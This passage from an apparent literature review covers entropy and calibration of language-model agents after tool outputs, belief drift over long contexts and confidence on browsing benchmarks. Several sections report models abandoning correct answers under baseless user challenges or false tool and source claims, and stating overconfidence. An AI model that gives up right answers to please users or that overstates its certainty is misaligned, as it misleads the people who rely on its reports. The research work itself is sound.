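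Entropy neurons also reduce copying, but only slightly. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave the small model Phi-1.5 false statements and disabled these neurons. Of the answers that had matched neither the model's memory nor the false statement, 2.5% switched to the statement, compared with 0.3% when they disabled random neurons. Only 0.4% of the answers from memory switched. Which source the model uses must therefore depend mostly on its other parts.

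Yeh and Li compared a model's internal state just before it begins to answer, with and without a relevant document. In the later layers, the state with the document moved back towards the state without it, which they take as a sign that these layers rely more on stored knowledge. But a small change in the internal state can have a large effect on the answer. With a relevant document, Gemma 3 27B correctly answered 65.2% of the TriviaQA questions it had failed from memory.

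### Evidence from newer models

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Soudani and colleagues chose their models to match those used in earlier work. No one seems to have fully repeated their five tests on models from 2025 or 2026. Yeh and Li came closest by checking something like axiom 1 on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 and Qwen3-Next-80B. For questions that a model answered correctly both with and without a relevant document, they tested whether the document raised the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

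The log-probability rose significantly in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, including all of those for TriviaQA and StrategyQA but none for Natural Questions. For Llama 4 on Natural Questions, it fell by enough that a test for a fall would have been significant. So even a helpful document doesn't always make newer models more certain of a right answer. Yeh and Li didn't test whether uncertainty rises after a model switches to a wrong answer, which matters more for an agent.

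There is also evidence that high token entropy can be a useful warning of hallucination, meaning content without factual support. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) found a correlation of 0.85 between the two in 2,000 retrieval-based answers. Among low-entropy answers, 94% had factual support, while 72% of high-entropy answers contained hallucinations. Of 100 sampled high-entropy failures, 67 came from a top-ranked passage that was related to the question but factually contradictory.

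This result is compatible with the failure of axioms 2 and 4, because every answer in that study was given with retrieved text. Entropy can rank such answers well even if retrieval has lowered it for all of them. But the result conflicts with those of Kuleshova and colleagues, who also compared answers given with documents. On two of their four datasets, the entropy scores of supported and unsupported answers overlapped heavily. Entropy seems to depend enough on the task that a cut-off chosen on one dataset may not work on another.

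Agents complicate this further because the documents they retrieve depend on their own queries. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) notes that earlier uncertainty methods for retrieval work only when a system fetches documents once and puts them in the prompt. In a longer search, a reasoning mistake can lead to a bad query that returns unhelpful pages.

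## Token entropy after a tool responds

When a search result arrives partway through a task, an agent usually takes another step before answering, such as commenting on the result, rewording its query, opening a page or changing its plan. Researchers who train agents often measure the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at this point, partly because they can measure it at every step without knowing the right answer. Studies disagree about whether entropy rises or falls after a tool responds, and a change in either direction may have little to do with how confident the agent is in its answer.

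### What token entropy includes

Suppose a model is certain that Manchester United play at Old Trafford, but could begin its next sentence with "The", "So", "Old" or "According", each with a probability of 25%. The entropy of its next token is 1.39 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Another model is unsure whether they play at Old Trafford or Wembley, but always begins with "The". Its entropy is zero at that token and rises only when it reaches the stadium's name.

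If w is the next token and A is the final answer, the entropy of w has two parts:

$$H(w) = I(w; A) + H(w \mid A)$$

The mutual information I(w; A) is how much the next token reveals about the final answer. H(w | A) is the uncertainty about the token that would remain if one knew the answer. For the model that is certain the answer is Old Trafford, H(w | A) is the full 1.39 nats. None of the studies below measured the two parts separately.

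Most tokens have almost no entropy. In reasoning without tools, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that about half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, while the top fifth were above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens tended to be words that link one part of the reasoning to the next, while the low-entropy tokens tended to be word endings, fragments of code and pieces of formulas. A model has to start a new passage after receiving a tool output, so some tokens there would probably have high entropy whatever the tool returned.

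### Studies in which entropy rises

*Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025), known as ARPO, includes a pilot experiment with two agents. One used a search engine to answer factual questions, and the other used a Python interpreter to solve computational problems. Entropy, computed over the model's whole vocabulary, rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, and it rose more after search results than after Python output. It also tended to rise early in the model's reasoning, but stayed below the level it reached after a tool output.

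Dong and colleagues suggest that tool output makes the next tokens harder to predict because it differs from the model's own reasoning. Search results are varied prose, while Python mostly returns plain numbers, which would explain the difference between the tools. The pilot didn't test this explanation, and it used different questions for each tool, which may account for some of the difference.

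*SimpleTIR* (2025), which describes a method for training code agents, gives a similar explanation for a more serious problem. An interpreter's output can contain tokens to which the model assigns extremely low probability. In one example, the model's own tokens had high probabilities in the first turn, but some had low probabilities in the second and third, and by the fourth the model was writing nonsense. High entropy here indicates that the model's writing is breaking down, not that its probability is split between two plausible answers.

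The rise may not last long. In *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning*, Chen, Dong and Dou (2025) ran a search agent ten times on each question and tracked its entropy from one tool call to the next. Entropy rose after a search result, fluctuated, then dropped sharply just before the next call. The drop makes sense if the model has already decided what to search for and is only writing the request.

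Over a whole run, entropy can stay high if the tool outputs are bad. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 runs from six scenarios. In clean runs, entropy decreased from step to step as the agent approached a solution. When they corrupted the tool outputs, for example with failed calls, missing data or false statements, entropy stayed relatively high from the middle of the run to the end. They note that this is a correlation, so it doesn't show that higher entropy caused the agents to fail.

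### Falling entropy in right and wrong runs

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AlphaDiana* that entropy often fell after tool outputs, whether the final answer was right or wrong. They tested Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B on competition mathematics and two sets of very difficult questions. They used each model with three harnesses, the programs that run the agent loop.

This result conflicts with ARPO's less than it seems to. Zhou and colleagues plotted entropy against each token's position after the tool output, so their curves begin after the call. A falling curve shows that the model's tokens become more predictable as it writes, but not that they are more predictable than before the call. The curve could start from the kind of peak that Dong and colleagues found.

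The relation between entropy and correctness also depended on the harness. When Gemma answered questions about images without tools or through a harness called OpenCode, many of its wrong runs were long and had low average entropy. Through another harness, ZeroClaw, wrong runs had higher entropy than right ones on average. The model and questions were the same, so a rule such as "distrust runs with high entropy" would help with ZeroClaw but mislead with OpenCode. But the agent rarely used tools in the ZeroClaw runs, so the difference may reflect the amount of tool use.

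### Useful calls and errors

An average over all tool outputs combines a page that answers the question with a page about something else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, separated the two. They averaged entropy over the passage r that the model wrote before tool call k and over the passage it wrote after the result, then took the difference:

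$$\Delta H_k = H(r_k) - H(r_{k-1})$$

GPT-4o-mini judged whether each call had produced relevant and useful information. The table gives the average change for two 8-billion-parameter models, multiplied by 1,000.

| Task | Qwen3: useful call | Qwen3: useless call | Llama 3.1: useful call | Llama 3.1: useless call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −37.3 | +17.8 | −41.0 | −1.0 |
| Questions needing several facts | −14.5 | +37.9 | +1.4 | +33.0 |
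| Longer web-style searches | −23.1 | +2.7 | −30.3 | +2.1 |

Entropy usually fell after useful calls and rose after useless ones, but the changes were small, at most about 0.04. However, Llama's entropy rose very slightly after useful searches for facts and fell very slightly after useless calls in mathematics. The judge could also see what the model wrote after the tool output. If a fluent, decisive reply made a call look more useful, the judgment and the entropy were not independent.

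Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that depended on correct answers and on the share of tool calls that lowered entropy. In the longer searches, the model's entropy fell by an average of 0.067 after useful calls, compared with 0.025 before this training. But it also fell by 0.041 after useless calls, more than it had fallen after useful calls before training. A drop of 0.025 was therefore no longer a reliable sign of a useful result. The share of useful calls rose only from 14% to 16%.

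Dong and colleagues had used entropy in nearly the opposite way, by making the agent try several continuations where entropy was high. Trying alternatives at uncertain points and rewarding tool calls that resolve uncertainty can both improve an agent, and neither method requires entropy to be a calibrated measure of confidence.

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified tool outputs without asking another model to judge them. Their agents carried out tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with automatic checks for whether each part of a request is complete. An output counted as an error if the tool reported one, as progress if more checks passed than before, and as ordinary if nothing changed. Ma and colleagues measured entropy over the first 120 tokens after each output and compared it across the kinds of output within the same run.

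In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, entropy in the first 20 tokens was 0.235 nats higher after errors than after ordinary outputs. After ProCredit training, which rewards each step that makes progress, the difference was 0.245 nats. Progress lowered the trained model's entropy by 0.093 nats in tokens 21 to 60. The two larger models also had higher early entropy after errors and lower entropy after progress.

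Training changed overall entropy by more than most of these differences. In tokens 21 to 60 after ordinary outputs, the small model's entropy was 0.57 nats before training, 0.37 after ProCredit, and 0.24 after a standard method that rewards only the final result. A cut-off of 0.4 nats would therefore have marked an ordinary output as uncertain before training and as certain after either method.

### Uncertainty about the next action

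Token entropy reflects uncertainty about both which action to take and how to word it. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (Xu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) measures only uncertainty about the next action. It uses Qwen3-8B on retail customer-service tasks, where the agent can call any of 16 tools or reply to the customer. Action entropy is the entropy of the probabilities of these 17 actions. Its maximum is 2.83 nats, when all are equally likely.

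Suppose the model has a 90% chance of calling a tool and a 10% chance of replying. If it calls a tool, it will look up an order 80% of the time and cancel one 20% of the time. The probabilities of looking up an order, cancelling one and replying are then 72%, 18% and 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.78 nats. The wording of the reply and the order number don't affect this entropy.

Xu and colleagues replayed the correct actions for each task up to a point where the agent looked up an order. They then gave the model either the true record or one of three corrupted outputs: an error message, a record with the wrong order status, or a record with a payment method that didn't belong to the customer. Everything before the output was identical, so any difference in the next action came from the corruption.

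The model usually gave one action nearly all the probability, and its median action entropy with the true record was about 0.005 nats. The middle columns of the table below therefore include only cases where entropy with the true record was at least about 0.01. The last column covers all cases and gives the number in which the probability of re-reading a record rose minus the number in which it fell.

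| Corrupted output | Entropy dropped below 0.01 | Most likely action changed | Re-reading: rises minus falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 15 of 22 | 15 of 22 | +32 of 53 |
| Wrong order status | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | +3 of 46 |
| Wrong payment method | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 | +13 of 37 |

After an error message, the entropy of the model's next action often fell because the model became almost certain to read a record again. The probability of re-reading rose in all 18 cases where it had much room to rise. Low entropy is reasonable here, but it reflects confidence about repeating the lookup, not about how to solve the customer's problem.

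The wrong order status had less consistent effects. In two cases where the model had been almost certain, action entropy rose above 0.5 nats. The probability of re-reading rose in 17 cases and fell in 14, so the model showed no general tendency to check the false record. With the true record, the probabilities of writing (taking an action that changes the database) and of replying were so close to zero that neither gave a reliable signal immediately after the corruption.

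Xu and colleagues continued to replay the correct actions and recorded the model's most likely action at each later point. The wrong status changed that action 15 times, 9 of them to a write and none to a re-read. After an error message, 16 of the 28 changes were to a re-read. An agent with a false status may change an order when it should check the record again.

The false payment method never changed the most likely action, although the model's probabilities contained evidence of the contradiction. Xu and colleagues measured how surprising each record was given the tool's description, and again given the whole conversation. In 30 of 37 cases, the false payment method made the conversation less helpful for predicting the record, mostly because the true payment method had already appeared in the conversation. The model could still have been right to choose the same tool next, but action entropy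 ignores the details the model sends to that tool, where a false payment method would matter.

### What could reconcile the results

| Study | What entropy covers | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | First 10–50 tokens | Reasoning before the tool output | Rises, more for search |
| Chen and colleagues | Tokens up to the next call | Earlier tokens | Rises, fluctuates, then drops |
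| Zhou and colleagues | Tokens after the output, most likely candidates only | Earlier tokens after the same output | Often falls, whether the answer is right or wrong |
| Li and colleagues | Average over a passage | Passage before the call | Usually falls if useful, rises if useless |
| Ma and colleagues | First 120 tokens | Ordinary outputs in the same run | Higher after errors, lower after progress |
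| Wang and colleagues | Each step of a run | Clean runs | Stays higher from midway if outputs are bad |
| Xu and colleagues | 17 possible actions | True output at the same point | Often falls after an error message |

Much of the conflict could come from which tokens each study measures. Suppose a model's entropy averages 0.40 nats before a tool call, then 1.00 over the first 30 tokens afterwards and 0.30 over the next 270. Entropy rises sharply in the first 30 tokens, but the average over all 300 is 0.37, which is lower than before the call. Chen and colleagues found a rise and a later drop, which makes this explanation plausible. It is still a conjecture for ARPO and AlphaDiana, because no study has applied both measurements to the same runs.

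The entropy formula may matter too. Zhou and colleagues recorded only the K most likely tokens at each position and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. If K is 5 and a model gives five tokens 20% each, entropy is 1.61 nats whether it is calculated over the full vocabulary or the top five. If the model then gives one token 50% and spreads the rest evenly over 100 others, entropy over the full vocabulary rises to 3.00 nats, but entropy over the top five falls to 0.22 because the calculation leaves out 96 of the 100 alternatives. This is an extreme case, and the two methods give nearly the same result when one token has almost all the probability. Nobody has tested how often they diverge after tool outputs.

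The mix of useful and useless outputs probably also differs between studies. In Li and colleagues' longer searches, the judge rated 86% of Qwen3-8B's calls useless before the entropy training, so an average over all calls by such an agent mostly describes what happens after useless ones. Li and colleagues prepared their models with the same data as ARPO, so ARPO's agents may also have made many useless calls, but Dong and colleagues didn't separate these from the useful ones.

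Search and code may also affect entropy differently, as ARPO suggests. Li and colleagues found that entropy rose more or fell less on questions needing several facts than in mathematics, for both models and for useful and useless calls alike. However, the changes in longer searches were closer to those in mathematics, so the type of tool can't be the whole explanation. Tool outputs might also be more typical of newer models' training data. That would fit the falling entropy in AlphaDiana, but it is also a conjecture.

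Ma and colleagues found higher entropy after errors, while Xu and colleagues often found lower entropy. An agent can have high confidence in retrying a failed call but low confidence in how to word a description of the failure, so token entropy would rise while action entropy fell. The tasks could also explain the difference, since repeating a failed lookup is simpler than working out why a complicated request to an app went wrong. Researchers would need to measure both kinds of entropy after the same errors to tell which explanation is right.

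The findings also differ on how long the effect lasts. Wang and colleagues found high entropy through the second half of runs with bad tool outputs, but in Xu and colleagues' test the median change in action entropy was almost zero from the next step onwards. Xu and colleagues corrupted one output and then kept the agent on the correct path, whereas a freely running agent can act on a false record and create new problems for itself, which may keep its entropy high. Nobody has tested this by comparing free and replayed runs with the same corruption.

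### When low entropy can count as confidence

Low entropy shows confidence only about the choice that the probabilities cover. When a model writes a name or number as its answer, low entropy means that it strongly favours one continuation of that answer. When the probabilities cover a list of actions, low entropy means that the model strongly favours one action. In the first few words after a search result, low entropy may only mean that the model always starts its comments the same way.

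Even low entropy at the answer does not necessarily mean the answer is likely to be right. In single-step retrieval, entropy could fall when a model switched to a wrong answer, and in AlphaDiana it often fell before wrong answers too. To use entropy as a confidence score, one would have to check how often answers at each entropy level are right, using the same model, tools and harness and measuring at the same point in the text. One would have to repeat the check after further training, especially if the training rewarded low entropy, because the model may have learned to produce it even after useless results.

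A change in entropy is more informative when it can be compared with a good baseline, such as an ordinary output in the same run. A rise after an error can then be a reason to look more closely, but the absence of a rise is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. When Xu and colleagues inserted the wrong payment method in cases where the model had been nearly certain of its next action, action entropy rose by at most 0.002 nats.

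## Belief and confidence as text accumulates over many turns

The entropy studies mostly follow a model for a few steps after a tool output. By the end of a long task, the context may hold dozens of outputs and everything the model wrote about them, so small effects can add up. Most research on this buildup uses conversations rather than tool use, and measures whether a long context changes a model's answers and whether its confidence still matches its accuracy after many turns.

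### How reading and research change stated views

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models to support or oppose political statements on 51 subjects, such as gun control and single-use plastics. The models then read up to 80,000 words of political writing, or researched a political topic or figure with a web-search agent, and responded to the same statements again. Half of the topics leaned conservative and half progressive.

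The models also carried out tasks in which their choice of tool implied a political position. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which position each choice reflected. The table gives the share of answers or choices that changed.

| Model | Stated view: reading | Stated view: research | Tool choice: reading | Tool choice: research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
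| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

Deliberate pressure had a larger effect on some models. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers after debating another model and 72.7% after one-sided persuasion, although those tests used moral and safety questions.

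Stated views changed less after research than after reading, probably because the research agent kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole documents. Tool choices changed about as much after research as after reading. After research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated views but 9.9% of its tool choices, so asking an agent for its opinion may not reveal that its behaviour has changed.

Some of these changes may be noise, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice, and GPT-5-mini's judgments could also vary. GPT-5's stated views moved a net 7.2 percentage points towards conservative positions after it read conservative material, and 1.4 points towards progressive positions after it read progressive material. Since 13.5% of its answers changed overall, many of the changes must have cancelled out.

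Geng and colleagues also had four commercial models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of two conservative and two progressive texts. Reading more of the conservative texts generally changed more answers, up to 80,000 tokens, while the progressive texts usually changed answers early or not at all. The team chose texts already known to change answers, and the models mostly started with progressive views, which left more room to move in the conservative direction. The longer extracts also contained more arguments, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length.

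To see whether specific information was responsible, Geng and colleagues blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each question. On a selection of conservative texts and questions, Grok 4 changed its answer 90% of the time, both with the full text and with those sentences missing. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than its relevant facts. But Grok 4 also changed its answer 90% of the time when it read only the 200 related sentences, or even just the top 50. Political books repeat their arguments, so the related sentences and the rest of the text may each have been enough to change the answer.

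The study shows that reading can change what a model says and does, but it can't show miscalibration because the questions have no correct answers. A model that changes its mind after reading a good argument may be right to do so. The yes-or-no format also doesn't record the size of each change, so going from 51% support for a policy to 49% counts as a change, but going from 95% to 55% doesn't.

### Confidence as hints accumulate

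In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used questions with right answers. At each turn, the model received another hint and made a guess, and the researchers measured its confidence in that guess. In one game, the model had to name a city. If the answer was Bogor, Indonesia, the model might know after four turns that the city was inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia. Another game used yes-or-no questions about an object, and two quiz sets, GRACE and TrickMe, had clues that became more specific.

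Conversations varied in length, so they grouped the guesses into B levels according to how far through the conversation they came:

$$\text{InfoECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here acc_b and conf_b are the average accuracy and confidence at level b. Ordinary ECE groups answers by confidence rather than by level. InfoECE penalizes miscalibration less, because overconfidence on one question can cancel underconfidence on another at the same level.

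Besides stated confidence and agreement among samples, the study used two scores based on token probabilities. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to answering "true" when asked whether its guess is right. P(Sufficient) is the probability it assigns to answering that the hints are enough to show its guess is the only right answer. The table gives InfoECE for the two largest models.

| Confidence score | Llama 3.1 70B: cities | Llama 3.1 70B: GRACE | Qwen2.5 72B: cities | Qwen2.5 72B: GRACE |
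|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Agreement of samples | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| P(Sufficient) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Stated confidence was far too high even though every hint was true and relevant. Llama named the right city only 18.6% of the time, largely because the early hints fit many cities. Similarly, when an agent has confirmed only some of the details in a question, several answers may still fit.

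P(Sufficient) did much better in the city game, at least for Llama, and it is a sensible measure when several answers are still possible. It didn't help Qwen on GRACE, where the clues point to a single answer from the start. An appendix gives the 70B Llama model an error of 0.35 for P(Sufficient) in the city game, but the main results give that figure for the 8B model, so one of the two is probably mislabelled.

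### Information or the number of turns?

A model's confidence could rise during a conversation just because the conversation gets longer. To test this, Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced the latest hint with a useless exchange, such as a question about whether the city has people living in it, answered yes. They then compared each model's confidence with its confidence one turn earlier, across four models, two games and five ways of measuring confidence.

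Average confidence rose in 31 of the 40 comparisons after a real hint, but in only 14 after a useless one, and it fell in the other 26. Stated confidence never changed by more than about 5 points after a useless hint. An extra turn alone doesn't generally make these models more confident. P(True) was an exception in the city game, where useless hints raised it by 12 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 15 points for Qwen2.5 72B.

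P(Sufficient) usually fell after useless hints, and the researchers count this in its favour. But under Bayes' theorem, a hint with no information should leave confidence unchanged. For Llama 70B, the score fell from 14% to 3% in the city game. For Qwen 72B, it fell from 65% to 53% after a useless hint and to 52% after a real one, so in that case it barely distinguished between them.

*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) also found no general rise in confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 answered a question and then responded to four neutral requests, such as to elaborate. Average confidence on factual questions didn't change. On open-ended questions it fell by 9.4 points for Claude and rose by 2.6 for GPT-5.2. This is weak evidence, because each model answered only five questions of each type and factual confidence was already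 near 100%.

Rodionov and colleagues got a contrasting result when they put earlier exchanges about unrelated problems before a maths problem. Qwen3-32B gave its highest confidence score to 78.4% of its partial solutions, compared with 62.0% for the same solutions without the earlier exchanges. This may differ from the result for useless hints because solving a maths problem takes up much more text than a hint, or because Qwen3-32B was rating long written reasoning while the models in the guessing games were rating a short answer. Tool outputs are often long, so the result for useless hints may not apply to an agent that has opened several irrelevant pages.

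The form in which a model receives information can also affect its confidence. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced the sequence of hints with a short summary, accuracy changed by less than a point on average. But in the city game, Llama 8B's stated confidence fell from 87% to 73%, while Llama 70B's rose from 81% to 88%. Many agents summarise their history to save space, and this could change their confidence without any new evidence.

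### Calibration under repeated challenges

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used pressure instead of hints in the later turns. Three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from TriviaQA, SciQ and Natural Questions. A simulated user then challenged each answer, right or wrong, by asking something like "Are you certain about that?" or suggesting a different answer. The challenges continued until the model changed its answer, up to a maximum of five turns.

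The table shows the average ECE over the three question sets, before and after the first challenge. Token-level confidence here is the length-corrected probability of the answer. MTCal is the researchers' proposed correction.

| Model | Token-level: turn 1 | Token-level: turn 2 | Stated: turn 1 | Stated: turn 2 | MTCal: turn 1 | MTCal: turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
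| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

A single challenge made calibration worse for every model. The models switched from right answers to wrong ones much more often than they corrected wrong ones, and their confidence didn't fall accordingly. In 23.7% of the Llama conversations where token-level confidence rose after the challenge, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

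Another test suggests why. The researchers computed the token-level confidence of each turn's answer from the original question alone. The next table compares this with MTCal, which also uses the conversation. The results appear to be for TriviaQA.

| Model and score | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, question only | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
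| Qwen, question only | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Gemma, question only | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Llama, MTCal | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, MTCal | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gemma, MTCal | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA rose from 0.06 to 0.26 after one challenge, but ECE for the same answers hardly changed over five turns when the model didn't see the conversation. The conversation itself therefore seems to have inflated the probabilities. The later turns are a selected group, though, because they include only conversations in which the model had kept its answer until then.

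MTCal is a small neural network that takes a language model's internal activations and outputs a confidence score. It is trained to predict the share of correct answers among those given at the same turn with similar token-level confidence. The language model doesn't change, but the method needs access to its activations, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

In one example, a model correctly named Henry IV as the first king of the House of Lancaster. MTCal's score rose from 0.65 to 0.69 and then 0.75 as the model kept this answer under pressure, and fell to 0.44 when the model switched to Henry of Grosmont. A related method, ConfChat, uses these scores while the model is writing, along with the words the model favoured in the first turn. ConfChat raised first-turn accuracy by an average of 1.3% and kept Llama's accuracy fairly stable under later challenges.

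### From users to tools

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) provide evidence that these models give in for reasons other than seeking the user's approval, so an agent reading web pages may also be vulnerable. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 on multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly, and added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was the user's own belief, and a lookup tool was among the most influential sources.

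The models also followed the user's false claim about as often when told that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer, so the effect remains even when there is no user to please.

When the user reported what a lookup tool had returned, most models followed the claim nearly as often as when they had called the tool themselves. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that models rarely adopted false numbers supplied by the user, but in their test the user didn't attribute the numbers to a tool. The claimed origin of information may therefore matter more than who delivers it.

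Models that resist false claims can also resist correct ones. On a set of questions where the suggested answer was right half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and a credible source's in 27%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. An agent built on Opus 5 might therefore keep more of its right answers after reading a false page than one built on Sonnet 5, but it might also ignore more pages that would have corrected it. When Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights that supported deference to users in two small open models, the models also became less responsive to credible sources. They measured answers, not calibration, so the parallel with tool outputs is stronger for changes in answers than for confidence.

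Kawada and Kellis extend their account of single reports to a series of them. Let L_0 be the initial log-odds of an answer, w the share of the log-odds that survives each report, and φ the push from one report in favour of that answer. If w and φ stay the same, n such reports give

$$L_n = w^n L_0 + \varphi\,(1 + w + \dots + w^{n-1})$$

With w at 0.4, the model would lose its initial belief quickly. Initial odds of 10 to 1 against the answer shrink to 1.4 to 1 after two reports and 1.2 to 1 after three, before counting the effect of the reports themselves. That effect levels off at 1.67φ, so ten agreeing reports would raise the model's confidence only slightly more than two would, whether they were independent or copies of one page. In tests, a second report did add less than the first, and the order of the reports mattered. It is unknown whether the formula holds over dozens of web pages,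 most of which don't simply state an answer.

Other features of the conversation studies carry over less easily to agents. The simulated user's challenges contained no evidence, so ignoring them was usually right, whereas a search result may be a good reason to change an answer. A calibrator trained on baseless challenges, such as MTCal, could learn to distrust any changed answer, including one the agent has just corrected. Judging the answer from the question alone would also ignore the pages that support it. In the guessing games, every hint was true, and the researchers kept only conversations that eventually reached the right answer. Of these studies, only the research condition in Geng and colleagues used real web searches, and its questions had no right answers.

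An agent's context also contains many of its own earlier guesses. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six open models gave up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining. An agent could present its answer this way at the end of a search and keep the retrieved pages in its context, but the experiments covered only ordinary question answering, not answers taken from a tool.

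## Calibration of browsing agents on search benchmarks

In the conversation studies, researchers decided what the model would read. On a browsing benchmark, the agent chooses its own searches and pages, and researchers compare its stated confidence with how often its final answers are correct. This setup is closer to how people use agents, but it makes the cause of a calibration error much harder to identify.

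### How the benchmarks work

BrowseComp and its successors ask for short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The question writers choose an answer first, then describe it through indirect clues. One question in the Chinese benchmark *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) asks for a TV drama whose second female lead entered show business in 1993, whose first female lead has a husband from Huzhou, and whose male lead later performed at China's televised Spring Festival Gala.

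The writers revised any question whose answer appeared on the first page of results from Baidu, Bing or Google. They then dropped questions that a colleague could answer within ten minutes and those with more than one valid answer, which left 289 of the original 480.

The agent gives an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%. A grader marks the answer right or wrong, and the researchers calculate expected calibration error (ECE) over five 20-point bins. The grading prompt counts a missing confidence score as 100%.

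### Search products on Chinese questions

Zhou and colleagues tested nine search products by having people type the questions into them. The last column below adds accuracy and ECE. As with the small search agents, this sum is a rough guide to average confidence, which can't exceed it.

| Product | Accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 42.9% | 9% | 52% |
| Doubao, standard | 18.7% | 37% | 56% |
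| Grok 3, research | 12.9% | 39% | 52% |
| Perplexity, research | 22.6% | 53% | 76% |
| Yuanbao | 12.2% | 56% | 68% |
| Kimi, deep think | 8.0% | 58% | 66% |
| Doubao, deep search | 26.0% | 61% | 87% |
| DeepSeek, deep think | 7.6% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek, standard | 4.8% | 66% | 71% |

Deep Research did well partly because it was the most accurate and partly because it seems to have been less confident than Doubao's deep search mode. Its average confidence must have been between 34% and 52%. With Doubao's apparent level of confidence, its ECE would have been about 44%.

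Only two pairs of results compare roughly the same model with and without browsing, both for DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-R1's ECE was 59% without browsing and 65% in the deep think search mode. DeepSeek-V3's ECE was 72% without browsing and 66% in the standard search mode, assuming that this mode ran on V3. Zhou and colleagues conclude that search increases calibration error, but they cite only the R1 pair.

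R1 and V3 both seem to have become about ten points less confident with search. The sum of accuracy and ECE, a rough estimate of average confidence, fell from 82% to 73% for R1 and from 81% to 71% for V3. R1's calibration error still grew because its accuracy fell by more than its confidence, from 23.2% to 7.6%.

The way the questions were written may also have put DeepSeek's search at a disadvantage. The writers tested each question on web-enabled versions of GPT-4o and DeepSeek, and made it harder if both kept finding the answer easily. DeepSeek's product also searched only once per question, which is unlikely to be enough when the answer isn't on the first page of results.

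The nine search products in the study had an average ECE of 49%, compared with 67% for the 15 models without browsing. The difference doesn't show that browsing improves calibration, because the products use different models, instructions and search systems. The two Doubao modes are a closer comparison, although both can search. The deep search mode was 7 points more accurate than the standard mode, but its ECE was 24 points higher, so its confidence seems to have risen far more than its accuracy.

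### Newer models with the same tools

Two benchmarks from June 2026 remove some of these differences by giving every model the same tools. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 questions about Korean subjects for *K-BrowseComp* and allowed ten searches for each. For *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a program assembled 544 questions from links between Wikipedia pages, and people checked the questions. The agents could search the web and open pages. The table shows some of the models from each benchmark.

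| Model | K-BrowseComp: accuracy | K-BrowseComp: ECE | LoHoSearch: accuracy | LoHoSearch: ECE |
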